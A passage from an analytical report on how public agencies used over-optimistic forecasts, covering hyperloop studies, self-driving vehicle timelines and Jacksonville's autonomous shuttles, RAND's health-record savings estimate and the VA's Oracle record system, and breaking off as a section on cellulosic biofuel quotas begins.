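The studies used little public money. NOACA's $600,000 came from its own funds, Ohio's transport department, the state turnpike commission and the Cleveland Foundation, a charity. Cleveland Scene gives the foundation's share as $200,000, which leaves about $400,000 from public bodies, or $1 for every $65,000 of the line's estimated construction cost. Missouri's study used no taxpayers' money, according to Smart Cities Dive, because Black & Veatch donated $400,000 of its services. Columbus, Ohio, paid for a separate study through its regional planning body, so total public spending was higher, but private investors lost far more.

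Staff time is harder to count because it rarely appears in a project's budget. NOACA's executive director and chief operating officer both served on the study team. The agency also held public events, including one where 412 people tried a virtual-reality hyperloop and more than 97% of those surveyed called the line a good idea. In Missouri, the president of the state university system sat on the panel, whose members toured the test track in Nevada. The officials involved could have spent this time on buses, roads or ordinary trains.

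Congressman Tim Ryan of Ohio took credit for helping to include hyperloop in the 2021 infrastructure act, which let hyperloop developers apply for federal grants. Gordon objected that the same regions had pressing needs that proven projects could meet. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but there is little evidence that hyperloop delayed any particular alternative. The 2021 act also provided large sums for rail, and The Delaware Gazette reports that the Columbus planners were pursuing passenger rail alongside hyperloop.

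The studies' defenders can reasonably say that $400,000 is a cheap way to learn about a technology that might have transformed the region. A study built on the vendor's specifications can be a useful first filter, because a project that fails on its maker's own figures needs no further work. The Great Lakes study did show that Cleveland to Chicago alone was a poor investment at 7%. But a pass means only that the technology is worth testing. The study recommended seeking public money for an environmental review of the route, and NOACA's head, Grace Gallucci, said she was "sold to move to the next step". That review would not have shown whether a capsule could reach 760 mph.

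## Transport plans and the arrival date of self-driving vehicles

Self-driving vehicles, unlike the hyperloop, have arrived, but years later than most developers had promised. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. Several of the companies that promised a date have since given up. Regional planners heard these promises while writing their long-range plans. Most built nothing in response, but Jacksonville, Florida, built a transit line.

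### The promised dates

In August 2016 Ford announced plans for a high-volume driverless car for ride services in 2021, in a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016). The car would drive itself within a limited area, with no human ready to take over, which engineers call level 4 automation. BMW and Volvo were also planning driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

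The table lists these promises and four later ones. Each slip is the time from the end of the promised period to the arrival, or to December 2026 if the promise is still unmet.

| Company and date of promise | Promise | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless car in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in October 2022 | Never came true |
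| BMW and Volvo, 2016 | Driverless cars by 2021 | Both still sell cars that need a driver | Nearly 5 years so far |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most rides driverless by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and people still drive most of its rides | Nearly 5 years so far |
| Waymo, November 2017 | Driverless rides for the public within a few months | Waymo opened them to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 | More than 2 years |
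| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Large-scale driverless taxi service in several cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise charged its first driverless fares in June 2022, and GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 | 2.5 years to a small service; never came true at scale |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough cars for up to a million trips a day by 2022 | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 | Nearly 4 years so far |
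| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car | 4.5 years to supervised rides; no million |

None of these promises came true on time, and only Waymo's first one has come true in full. An agency correcting new dates by the average past slip would have to decide how to count Ford and GM. Leaving them out would make the industry's record look much better than it is. But all of these promises are among the best known in the industry, so they may overstate how often such dates fail.

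Some of the promises were more careful than their headlines. GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. Vanian (2017) reports in Fortune that Ammann also called safety the deciding factor in when to remove the driver. Ford announced an intention, but the headline of Government Technology's *Ford: We Will Mass-Produce Fully Driverless Cars by 2021* stated it as a promise. A planner who copied only the year into a spreadsheet would have left out the conditions attached to it.

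By late 2026 Waymo's service was growing quickly. It reached 14 cities in September, when it began opening driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, including Orlando and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California Public Utilities Commission figures show that Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Even if rides in its other cities doubled that total, Waymo would be giving about 100,000 rides a day, a tenth of the million it once spoke of.

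### A national target: Britain and 2021

In its November 2017 Budget, the British government said that it wanted to see fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on the country's roads by 2021. Ford, BMW and Volvo had named the same target year in 2016. The Budget presented the date as an ambition rather than a forecast, so the companies' influence is likely but hard to prove. The government's ambition may in turn have influenced other companies. In October 2018, almost a year after the Budget, the software company Oxbotica and the London taxi firm Addison Lee said that they would offer self-driving rides in London by 2021.

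No such service opened in 2021. In April of that year ministers said that cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which steers in slow motorway traffic at up to 37 mph, could legally count as self-driving within months. That would have met the target in name only, because the Budget had described cars without a human operator. The government then moved the official date to 2025, and later to 2026. In June 2025, less than eight years after setting the target, it said that the full legal framework would take effect in the second half of 2027, about six years after the original date. Small commercial pilots would be allowed from spring 2026.

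This mistake probably did the public little harm, because much of the government's response was legal work that Britain needed whether the cars came in 2021 or 2027. The government asked the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review legislation in Britain, to work out who is responsible when nobody is driving. They reported in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The mistake would have done much more harm if the government had rebuilt motorways for 2021.

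### What regional planners did

American metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) were more cautious. Erick Guerra, a planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania, looked at the long-range plans that the 25 largest MPOs had in force in spring 2014. Only Philadelphia's plan mentioned driverless vehicles, in a sidebar about uncertainty, according to the Government Technology article *Ironically, Government Planners Don't Have Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*.

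Guerra interviewed 15 planners. Nearly all knew a good deal about self-driving vehicles and expected them to have large effects, but they did not know what to write in an official plan. One compared the task to "pondering the imponderable". Planners in San Francisco, Seattle and Atlanta had begun testing scenarios, but that work did not yet appear in their formal plans.

*Planning for Cars that Drive Themselves* (Guerra, 2016) reports that most of the models from the three regions predicted that self-driving cars would increase the miles driven by 5% to 20%, and that people would walk, cycle and use public transport less. The only scenario with less driving included a charge of $1.65 a mile. New suburban railways and wider highways tended to look like worse investments once the effects of self-driving cars were included.

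A transport plan adopted in 2014 had to look ahead to at least 2034. A metropolitan planning organization (MPO) that believed the companies' forecasts would have assumed that self-driving cars would arrive earlier than they did. An MPO that left the cars out was also wrong, because they arrived well within the plan's period, but it could correct the omission at the next update.

Many metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) were slow to plan for self-driving vehicles. *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning* (Miller, Pendyala and colleagues, 2020) found that 12 of 52 MPOs had developed policies on them, covering areas such as infrastructure, safety and data-sharing. Most of the others only mentioned the main issues and stressed the uncertainty. *Planning for uncertain transportation futures* (McAslan, Kenney and colleagues, 2024), which drew on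 the plans of the largest MPOs and interviews with staff at 17 of them, found that most still had not changed how they thought about new technology.

Part of the reason is that MPOs forecast traffic with models built on past and current travel. McAslan and colleagues point out that such models cannot account for a technology with no travel history. MPOs also have little power over land use, so many can only advise local governments about new technology and direct some money towards it.

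In 2016 Florida required its metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) by law to consider, in their long-range plans, the infrastructure changes that self-driving vehicles and similar technologies would need. *Surveying Florida MPO Readiness to Incorporate Innovative Technologies* (Srinivasan, Lugo and colleagues, 2016) found that about a third of the state's 27 MPOs already mentioned self-driving vehicles in their plans. The researchers also asked what planners would need to decide when and how to include them. At least 19 of the 21 who replied wanted to know when the technology would be available and how fast people would adopt it.

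The state had in effect told planners to prepare for self-driving cars without saying when the cars would arrive. The survey came out in August 2016, the same month Ford offered a date. Srinivasan and colleagues made a better suggestion, that the state transport department set "dates of decision" at which it would consider changing its forecasting methods. An agency can choose such dates without knowing when the cars will arrive.

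### Jacksonville's autonomous shuttles

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA) runs the Skyway, a 2.5-mile elevated monorail that opened downtown in 1989. Its trains are wearing out and nobody makes the parts any more. In 2015 JTA's board decided to keep, modernise and expand the system. The following year JTA chose to do this with self-driving vehicles, and the project became the Ultimate Urban Circulator, or U2C.

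The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA) set out the plan in an application for federal money, *Automated Driving System Demonstration Grant*. Builders would remove the guide beam from the Skyway monorail and turn the track into an elevated roadway for small driverless vehicles, which would also run on ordinary streets. The system would grow to 10 miles, carry three times as many people as the Skyway and run every two to three minutes. Passengers would eventually be able to order a vehicle for a direct trip. A chart laid out the phases between 2018 and 2024.

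The planners took some precautions. JTA opened a test site in 2017 and wanted a "vehicle agnostic" roadway that would suit several makes, so that it would not depend on one supplier. This protected the city against choosing the wrong vehicle, but not against the possibility that driverless cars would not need a special roadway.

In 2021 the city council raised the local petrol tax by six cents a gallon, and about $247 million of the proceeds was to go to the later phases of the circulator. The first phase, known as NAVI, opened at the end of June 2025 and cost $65 million, of which the federal and state governments paid $25 million and JTA paid the rest. Its Ford vans run at street level along a 3.5-mile route, mostly on Bay Street, with an attendant behind the wheel. *Autonomous NAVI transportation system could face dead end* (Jacksonville Daily Record, 2025) reports that the service stops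 at 7 p.m. and does not run at weekends or during games at the football stadium.

About 6,400 people rode in the first four months, or 76 a day. JTA had projected 280 a day by 2035. Passengers rode free until October, when JTA introduced a $1.75 fare. Monthly ridership fell from 1,797 in September to 819 in November, according to News4Jax's *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership*. JTA made the shuttles free again in December. The city council's auditor attributed $7 million of JTA's $19 million deficit for the year to NAVI's operating costs.

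The Florida Times-Union estimated that each ride cost JTA $370. The service would still be expensive if ridership rose to the 280 a day that JTA forecast. If total costs stayed the same, each ride would then cost about $100 before construction costs. Spread over 20 years without interest, the $65 million construction cost is $3.25 million a year, which adds about $46 to each ride if 280 people travel every weekday.

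JTA's software supplier, Oxa, then decided to concentrate on industrial vehicles and planned to cut off service to the shuttles at the end of 2026. Under its old name, Oxbotica, it had promised London taxis by 2021. JTA's main contractor, Balfour Beatty, had agreed to provide the shuttle service for five years, which gave the authority some protection. Action News Jax reported that installing another company's software could take up to six months, and that the contractor was looking for a way to avoid running the shuttles manually in the meantime.

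Nat Ford, then JTA's chief executive, told council members it was unfair to judge the system on its early ridership. He was confident it would reach 280 riders a day once new downtown buildings opened, including a hotel, a museum and a university campus. His point about timing is reasonable, because the forecast was for 2035. But his argument also means the forecast depended on several property developers, whose schedules JTA did not control.

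He also argued that the shuttles cost a fraction of what a streetcar or light rail line would, which he put at $500 million to $1 billion a mile. NAVI cost about $19 million a mile. But Kansas City opened a 2.2-mile streetcar line in 2016 for about $102 million, or $46 million a mile, so a streetcar can cost far less than he claimed. Cost per mile is also a poor measure of value when few people ride. NAVI's construction cost came to about $855,000 for each daily passenger in the first four months.

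Supporters also claimed benefits outside transport. JTA calls NAVI the country's first permanent autonomous public transport in regular service, METRO Magazine reports, and officials say other cities have come to learn from it. The German manufacturer Holon plans a $100 million vehicle factory in Jacksonville, which the mayor, Donna Deegan, said would be part of $1.8 billion in benefits over 20 years. JTA has agreed to reserve 100 Holon vehicles, including 14 at $409,000 each. The factory may be worth having, but it gives the city a reason to keep buying shuttles that has little to do with ridership. The $1.8 billion figure also depends on a company's plans.

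Critics on the council disagreed about how else to spend the money. Rory Diamond wanted road repairs and credits for rides with companies such as Uber and Waymo, while Jimmy Peluso preferred rail. Each ride cost JTA $370, enough to pay for eighteen $20 taxi trips.

The full circulator would cost about $400 million: $65 million for NAVI, $240 million to convert the Skyway and $95 million to reach nearby neighbourhoods. *JTA unveils Skyway alternatives to build-out of autonomous U2C system* (Lister, 2026) reports that JTA presented six options for the Skyway in February 2026, including new automated trains, demolition and a walking trail. Stopping would also cost money, because JTA would have to repay a federal grant if the Skyway closed before the end of its official useful life. JTA also argues that the city cannot redirect the petrol tax without JTA's consent.

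In August 2026, as JTA faced cuts to staff and services, its interim chief executive, Cleveland Ferguson, said "everything is on the table" for the $247 million, according to Jacksonville Today's *JTA: 'Everything is on the table'* (2026). Most of the money was still unspent because JTA had built the cheapest phase first.

### What agencies lost by waiting

On 14 October 2026, anyone in Tampa could order a driverless taxi through an app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo's cars run on ordinary streets, so a city could get the service without ever having planned for it.

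Agencies had good reason to wait, at least on construction. The companies paid to develop the technology and took most of the losses when it was late. An agency that built nothing in 2016 kept its money and could see which kind of vehicle succeeded. Jacksonville could not have known in 2016 that it would be an ordinary-looking car that needed no track, which is a good argument for keeping the first purchase small.

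The comparison isn't entirely fair to Jacksonville, because a transit authority has to serve people who can't afford a taxi or don't own a phone, while a private company can choose where it operates and what it charges. Waiting also works less well for technologies that need public infrastructure, such as a power line, before they can operate.

Delays in writing rules and collecting data may have done more harm. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, so each mile of passenger travel requires nearly two miles of driving. How much this adds to traffic depends on how people would otherwise have travelled, since taxis with drivers also travel empty. The National Academies' *Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026), a guide for state and regional agencies, includes these empty trips among the effects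 that planners should consider. Officials in California can measure them because companies must report their mileage to the state. A reporting rule costs little and is useful even if the cars arrive later than forecast.

### Planning without a date

The guide starts from *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to results, how likely different futures are, or which results matter most. Self-driving vehicles fit this description well, because in 2016 planners could not have given a sound probability for each possible launch year.

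The National Academies recommend that agencies choose plans that work tolerably well in many different futures, rather than try to predict better. They also advise agencies to look for "on-ramps" and "off-ramps", the points at which officials can move a project forward or pause it as conditions change.

San Francisco's regional planners tested more than 90 projects against three futures that differed in growth, immigration, funding, climate policy and the spread of new technology. A $46.1 billion commuter-rail crossing between San Francisco and Oakland had a benefit-cost ratio of 2 in both futures where new technology was widespread. In the third, where growth was slow and new technology more limited, the ratio was 0.7. So much else varied between the futures that the difference cannot be attributed to technology. The exercise still showed officials that the project's costs could exceed its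 benefits. A single forecast might have hidden that risk. Averaging the three ratios would have hidden it too, since the average is about 1.6.

The guide proposes four steps for the years between plans. An agency identifies the trends its plan depends on, chooses a measure for each, sets a threshold that would prompt action, and assigns a named office to monitor the figures. The threshold is a *trigger* in the sense used here, though the action can be as modest as rerunning a traffic model.

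The guide's example for self-driving vehicles is less convincing than its method. The guide suggests counting each year's crashes involving these vehicles and changing where they may operate if the total passes a threshold. But total crashes would rise as the number of vehicles grew, even if each one became safer, so a rate per mile would be better. Crash data also would not help an agency decide when to reconsider a road or railway. For that, the agency could track the share of local trips taken in driverless vehicles and the miles those vehicles travel empty, and rerun its traffic forecasts once either figure passed a preset level.

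The researchers found no agency that had set specific thresholds of this kind for transport measures. Kentucky comes fairly close. Its state plan contains if-then statements, and officials monitor lorry traffic and use the results when they revise their list of road priorities every two years.

Five agencies tested parts of the guide in workshops and found it useful. According to the National Academies' companion report, they said afterwards that there were still no definitive best practices and that smaller agencies might lack the data and expertise required. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, finds that few agencies use formal methods for planning under deep uncertainty. It expects these methods to help most on expensive, long-lived projects, where a wrong guess can leave the public with an asset it no longer needs.

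## Savings forecasts and delivery schedules in health records

Electronic health records are digital versions of patients' medical files. The technology worked, and American hospitals and doctors adopted it at roughly the pace its supporters had forecast. Forecasts of its savings and delivery were much less accurate. A research institute's estimate of national savings helped build support for more than $35 billion in federal payments, but researchers have since found little sign of savings on that scale. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than nine million veterans, now expects to finish installing its own system more than three years late, at over twice its first cost estimate.

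### The $81 billion estimate

The savings estimate came from RAND. In *Health Information Technology*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) calculated what the United States could save if 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices used electronic records and related tools. RAND doesn't sell software, but Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox helped pay for the study, and Cerner's main business was selling these systems.

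Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) explain the method in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*. The team searched published and unpublished studies for evidence of savings from ten sources, five in hospitals and five in outpatient care. It then scaled these savings up to the whole country, using a projection of how fast hospitals and doctors would buy the systems. At the time, at most a quarter of hospitals and a fifth of doctors' offices had such a system. The team expected 90% adoption to take 15 years, because other industries had needed about that long to adopt new technology.

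At that point, greater efficiency could save $77 billion a year, mostly through shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and better use of drugs. Safer care could bring the total to $81 billion. The systems would cost about $8 billion a year. Because the savings would start low and rise steeply, Girosi and colleagues estimated them at five times the costs rather than ten. At that ratio, the country would still break even if 80% of the savings failed to appear.

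Hillestad and colleagues wrote in *Health Affairs* that their savings estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". The systems had to be connected to each other, widely adopted and used effectively, and health care had to change around them. The team also saw that this might not happen, because a hospital that prevents drug errors has fewer patients in its beds and so loses income, while the savings go to patients and insurers. RAND therefore urged the government to step in, with subsidies among the options.

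### From potential to expected savings

People who repeated the figure often dropped most of its conditions. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign health plan cited RAND for savings of up to $77 billion a year if most hospitals and doctors' offices adopted electronic records. The plan kept adoption, the one condition a government can easily pay for, and left out effective use and changes in care. RAND was partly responsible because it worded the claim almost the same way in one sentence of its summary, although it wrote elsewhere in the summary that the systems must be properly implemented.

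The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, had already objected to RAND's forecast in May 2008. RAND had estimated what the technology could achieve in favourable conditions, but Congress needed to know what it was likely to achieve under existing payment rules, which often penalised hospitals for cutting costs. CBO also pointed out that RAND had based its estimate on studies with favourable results and blamed poor implementation when studies found no effect or a harmful one. Leaving out the harmful results undermines the five-to-one margin, which allows for smaller savings than expected but not for the possibility that costs would rise.

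CBO also objected that RAND had counted savings from all future adoption, though many hospitals and doctors would have bought the systems without any new policy. In January 2009 CBO predicted that 45% of hospitals and 65% of doctors would have suitable records by 2019 under existing law. With the proposed subsidies, it expected 70% and 90%. The subsidies would therefore account for only 25 percentage points of adoption in each group.

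Congress passed the subsidies the following month in the HITECH Act, part of that year's economic stimulus. Doctors could receive up to $44,000 each from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and hospitals could receive millions. To qualify, they had to use certified systems in specified ways but did not have to show that they had saved money. The government eventually paid more than $35 billion.

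RAND's estimate was one of several reasons for the law, which also aimed to make care safer and revive the economy. To use the estimate in a budget, an official would have had to turn the potential saving into an expected one. Suppose the official thought each of the four conditions was 70% likely to hold if the earlier ones did, and that the country would save nothing unless all four held. The chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the expected saving would be about $19 billion a year instead of $81 billion.

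That is still more than twice the annual cost of $8 billion, so the subsidies could have been a reasonable bet even with a much smaller forecast. The all-or-nothing assumption is too pessimistic, because even partly connected systems would save some money, but the calculation also leaves out the chance that the systems would raise costs.

### The 2013 reassessment and later evidence

Two RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones (2013), returned to the estimate in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. In slides presenting that work, they reported that the country had not met any of the conditions. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals used even a basic system. Most systems could not exchange information with those of other vendors, and hospitals had had little incentive to demand it. Doctors found the software hard to use, perhaps because they were not the vendors'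 main customers. Most insurers still paid for each service separately, and many vendors designed their products mainly to support documentation and billing.

Kellermann and Jones blamed the design and use of the technology, not their RAND colleagues' analysis, and expected the benefits to follow once the country met the conditions. They also called the 2005 figures "predictions", although they had just quoted the passage that said they were not. Their defence of the analysis is fair to the original article, which stated its conditions clearly. But if every shortfall is blamed on unmet conditions, no result could show that the estimate was wrong, which makes it of little use to a budget office.

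RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) mentions that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since the original study. Spending might have grown even faster without electronic records, so the increase doesn't show whether they saved money.

The country has since met or nearly met the condition on adoption. By 2021, 96% of general hospitals had government-certified records. Among office-based doctors, 78% had certified records and 88% had a system of some kind. RAND's forecast of 90% adoption in 15 years was nearly right, though the subsidies helped.

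Evidence on savings is less encouraging. In a study of Medicare patients, the economist Leila Agha (2014) found that hospitals' charges rose by about 1.3% after they adopted the technology, with no savings even five years later. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2014), a study of thousands of hospitals, found that costs rose at first. After three years, costs fell at hospitals in favourable places, such as cities, but hospitals elsewhere still had higher costs after six years. This difference supports RAND's view that the technology saves money only in the right surroundings, and shows that it was unsafe to apply results from the best hospitals to the whole country. Both studies used data from before the subsidies began, when the systems were less mature.

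Electronic health records may have improved health more than they reduced spending. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) found that hospital death rates were worse at first but fell as the record systems matured. None of this evidence supports a savings figure anywhere near $81 billion a year.

### The veterans' record system

VA had used electronic records for decades before it bought a commercial system. Its own software, VistA, is more than 30 years old, expensive to maintain and poor at exchanging data with other hospitals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes three earlier efforts since 2001 to replace VistA, which VA abandoned because of poor planning, high costs and missing features.

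In June 2017 VA announced that it would buy the product the Department of Defense was already installing, so that service members' records would stay in the same system when they became veterans. In May 2018 it signed a ten-year contract with Cerner, one of the companies that had helped pay for RAND's study.

The first site, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to fix problems there, then added four sites in 2022, the year the software company Oracle bought Cerner. In April 2023 VA stopped again because veterans and clinicians reported that the system was not meeting expectations. The one exception was a hospital in North Chicago that VA shares with the military. At a congressional hearing on the restart, GAO's Carol Harris testified that finishing the rollout before the contract ended in 2028 would be "impossible," Healthcare Dive reported.

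VA resumed deployment in 2026 and brought the system to 13 more medical centres in six months, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, after taking three and a half years to reach the first six. It plans 26 more in 2027 and aims to reach all 170 by November 2031, as EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) reports. That would leave 125 sites for the last four years, or about 32 a year, so VA would have to speed up again after doubling its annual deployments in 2027.

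### Contract ceiling, programme cost and life-cycle cost

Much of the public argument about the system mixes up three kinds of figure. The *contract ceiling* is the most VA can spend with Oracle under the contract. The *programme cost* is everything VA spends to install the system, including its own staff, cabling and project management. The *life-cycle cost* adds the expense of running the system for years afterwards.

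| Date | Figure (billions of dollars) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | About 10 | Contract ceiling, over 10 years |
| January 2019 | 16.1 | VA's programme cost over 10 years: the contract plus 6.1 for infrastructure and management |
| October 2022 | 49.8 | Independent life-cycle cost: 32.7 for a 13-year installation and 17.1 for 15 years of running the system |
| August 2026 | About 27 | New contract ceiling |
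| September 2026 | About 48 | VA's life-cycle cost: about 37 for installation by 2031 and 11 for running the system |
| November 2026 | 56.5 | Life-cycle cost: 37.2 for installation by 2031 and 19.3 for another decade of running the system |

The ceiling covers only part of what VA spends. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) reports that VA had committed $13.84 billion to the programme by March 2025, including $5.85 billion for Oracle's contract. *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion* (Oliverio) reports that VA agrees individual pieces of work with Oracle and pays for time and materials up to the ceiling, rather than paying the full amount as a fixed sum.

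The headline of that article compares the first contract ceiling with a life-cycle cost of $48 billion, which makes the increase look almost fivefold. Similarly, GovExec (2025) reports that Tom Barrett, who chairs the House subcommittee overseeing the project, called $37 billion the life-cycle cost, although VA has since said that figure covers installation alone. Compared with earlier figures of the same kind, the contract ceiling has risen to 2.7 times its first level and VA's programme cost to 2.3 times, while the life-cycle cost is only 13% above the independent estimate of 2022.

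The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, made that estimate. If VA's latest figure for installation is right, the institute's estimate was 12% too low and VA's own 2019 estimate was 57% too low. The institute had the advantage of making its estimate after five sites had gone live. Even so, Congress had a fairly accurate warning for almost four years before the ceiling rose. VA had not replaced its $16.1 billion estimate, which GAO called "severely outdated and incomplete", so officials and lawmakers had two official-looking figures, one three times the other.

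Estimated running costs also rose, which the totals don't show, from about $1.1 billion a year in the 2022 estimate to about $1.9 billion in the latest one. VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, put running costs at $11 billion in September, and Harris put them at $19 billion in November. The two figures may cover different periods. *‘I’m not here to declare victory’* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO had by then waited more than a year for the analysis behind VA's estimate, and *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that auditors were still waiting for the records. Neil Evans, who runs the programme at VA, expressed "high confidence" in the installation figure because it now rests on real costs.

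### The vendor's errors

Oracle has said that the system Cerner delivered was not stable enough, and Mike Sicilia, Oracle's co-chief executive, told senators in November 2026 that Cerner's infrastructure was inadequate. He has an interest in blaming a company that Oracle bought after the work began, but GAO recorded problems under both owners. Before July 2023, the vendor regularly failed to resolve users' requests for help within the contract's time limits. Between April 2023 and September 2024, the system missed its target for avoiding outages in three of 18 months and its target for avoiding smaller incidents in five. A feature meant to keep pharmacists' and doctors' medication records consistent failed its tests in February 2024.

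Financial penalties seem to have helped. Since September 2023, VA has been able to reduce Oracle's bills when too few requests are resolved on time, and Oracle met those targets in the period GAO examined. It kept missing a related limit on how long any single request could stay open, but VA had set no penalty for that. VA and Oracle were fixing many other things at the same time, so the penalties may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the difference fits the theory that companies keep their promises more reliably when breaking them costs money.

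Oracle also made a forecast about cost. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) reports that in 2022 Sicilia told the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee that the company would absorb the cost of any "performance or workflow" issues above the $10 billion ceiling. Four years later Oracle asked for another $18.5 billion, and VA agreed to just under $17 billion. Sicilia says the commitment was sincere and Oracle paid to stabilise the system, move it to Oracle's cloud and make it faster. Lawrence could not explain how VA's negotiators had taken the promise into account. The promise was too vague to settle which costs Oracle would cover, and VA needed to turn it into precise contract terms while Oracle was still eager to make it.

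### The department's errors

GAO's strongest criticisms concern planning. VA's 2019 cost estimate covered only ten years, so it left out most of the cost of running the system. In September 2022 a deputy secretary told senators that a schedule through 2028 would be ready that autumn, but VA never released it. In November 2026 VA was preparing to double the number of sites but still had no complete master schedule, which would show how delays in one part of the work affect the rest.

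VA also made the system harder to deliver by changing it. By June 2024 it had made more than 1,500 configuration changes, and about 1,800 complex requests were still waiting in February 2025. VA had no consistent way to define staff roles, so many roles in the software were unused or overlapping, and some users had to log out and back in to do different parts of their jobs. VA's contracting documents cite "extensive site-specific customizations" as one reason the money ran out sooner than planned, though Lawrence told the House committee that VA had "hit the ceiling as planned". By the end of 2026, a contract meant to replace VistA throughout VA had paid for 19 of 170 sites, although some of the early spending on design and data will also benefit later sites.

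VA has never arranged an independent test of whether the system suits clinicians in daily use. GAO recommended one in 2023, but VA had not approved the money by late 2024. In December 2025, VA had not fully carried out 16 of GAO's 18 recommendations, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2025). That number fell to 14 by August 2026 and 11 by November.

Some of the extra cost is harder to attribute to either VA or the vendor. Sicilia said that the number of people the system must support at once had grown from 85,000 to 195,000, and connections to other software from about 60 to 190. VA had also planned to take over some of the work and later decided to leave it with Oracle. A department should know its own needs better than a vendor does, which suggests that much of this was VA's mistake. But Cerner had installed record systems in many hospitals and could have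 warned VA that the scope was too small. Neither GAO nor the hearings have established how much of the $17 billion increase came from each cause.

The military's experience suggests that VA itself contributed to the delays. The Department of Defense began installing the same product in 2017 and finished in March 2024, when VA had it at six sites. The comparison is rough because the two departments have different hospitals and configured the product differently. But VA had already failed three times to replace VistA, using different approaches, which also suggests that the vendor was not the only problem. A forecast based on how often VA had replaced VistA on time would have been much more pessimistic than the ten-year plan.

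### The case that the system has improved

Users' opinions were already improving before the restart. In 2022, 78% of respondents to VA's survey disagreed that the system helped them provide high-quality care. By September 2024, that share had fallen to 47%. The share who agreed that the system made them as efficient as possible rose from 5% to 13%, but 75% still disagreed.

VA argues that the 2026 sites show further progress. Its officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals generally meet their performance targets, and Lawrence said that each new group of sites had made fewer requests for help. GAO found no serious unresolved test problems at the new sites, so it closed two recommendations. Oracle's executive vice-president, Seema Verma, had already called the system "dramatically improved" before the restart. Sicilia was more cautious in November, when he told senators that he had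 not come to declare victory.

Outsiders have not confirmed most of this. EconoTimes reports that GAO has not checked whether VA's performance measures are valid or its data reliable, and that the latest user survey is unfinished. At the September hearing, a congressman cited reports that a VA facility had lost about 300 dermatology referrals, some for cancer patients, after the system arrived. In November, a congresswoman asked Verma how many patient-safety requests had been open for more than 90 days. *A 'signal' to government contractors* (Will, 2026) reports that Verma estimated 1,000 to 1,800, but also said that Oracle resolves such requests in weeks if not days.

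VA judges the new sites by 15 "return to normal" measures, such as the number of operations and outpatient visits. These are sensible safety checks, but a hospital can pass all of them by doing only as well as it did with VistA. To find out whether the new system is worth $56.5 billion, VA would also have to measure improvements over VistA, such as how much time the system saves clinicians or how many repeated tests it prevents.

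## Regulatory quotas set from producers' projections: cellulosic biofuel

The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for misjudging its record system out of its own budget. Under the US Renewable Fuel Standard, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used biofuel producers' forecasts to set quotas that oil refiners were legally required to meet.

In 2007 Congress set yearly volumes for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant fibre, rising from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022, although nobody was yet making it on a commercial scale. Refiners and importers of petrol and diesel had to buy their share, and proved it with certificates that producers issued for each gallon. By the end of each November, EPA had to project the next year's production, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. If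 the projection was below the volume in the law, EPA had to lower the quota to match.

EPA cut the quota by about 95% or more in each of the first four years, but producers made no cellulosic biofuel in 2010 and 2011. The table shows EPA data in millions of gallons. *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a court ruling by Judge Williams, gives the figures for 2010 to 2012, and EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2014) gives those for 2013.

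| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | EPA projection | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
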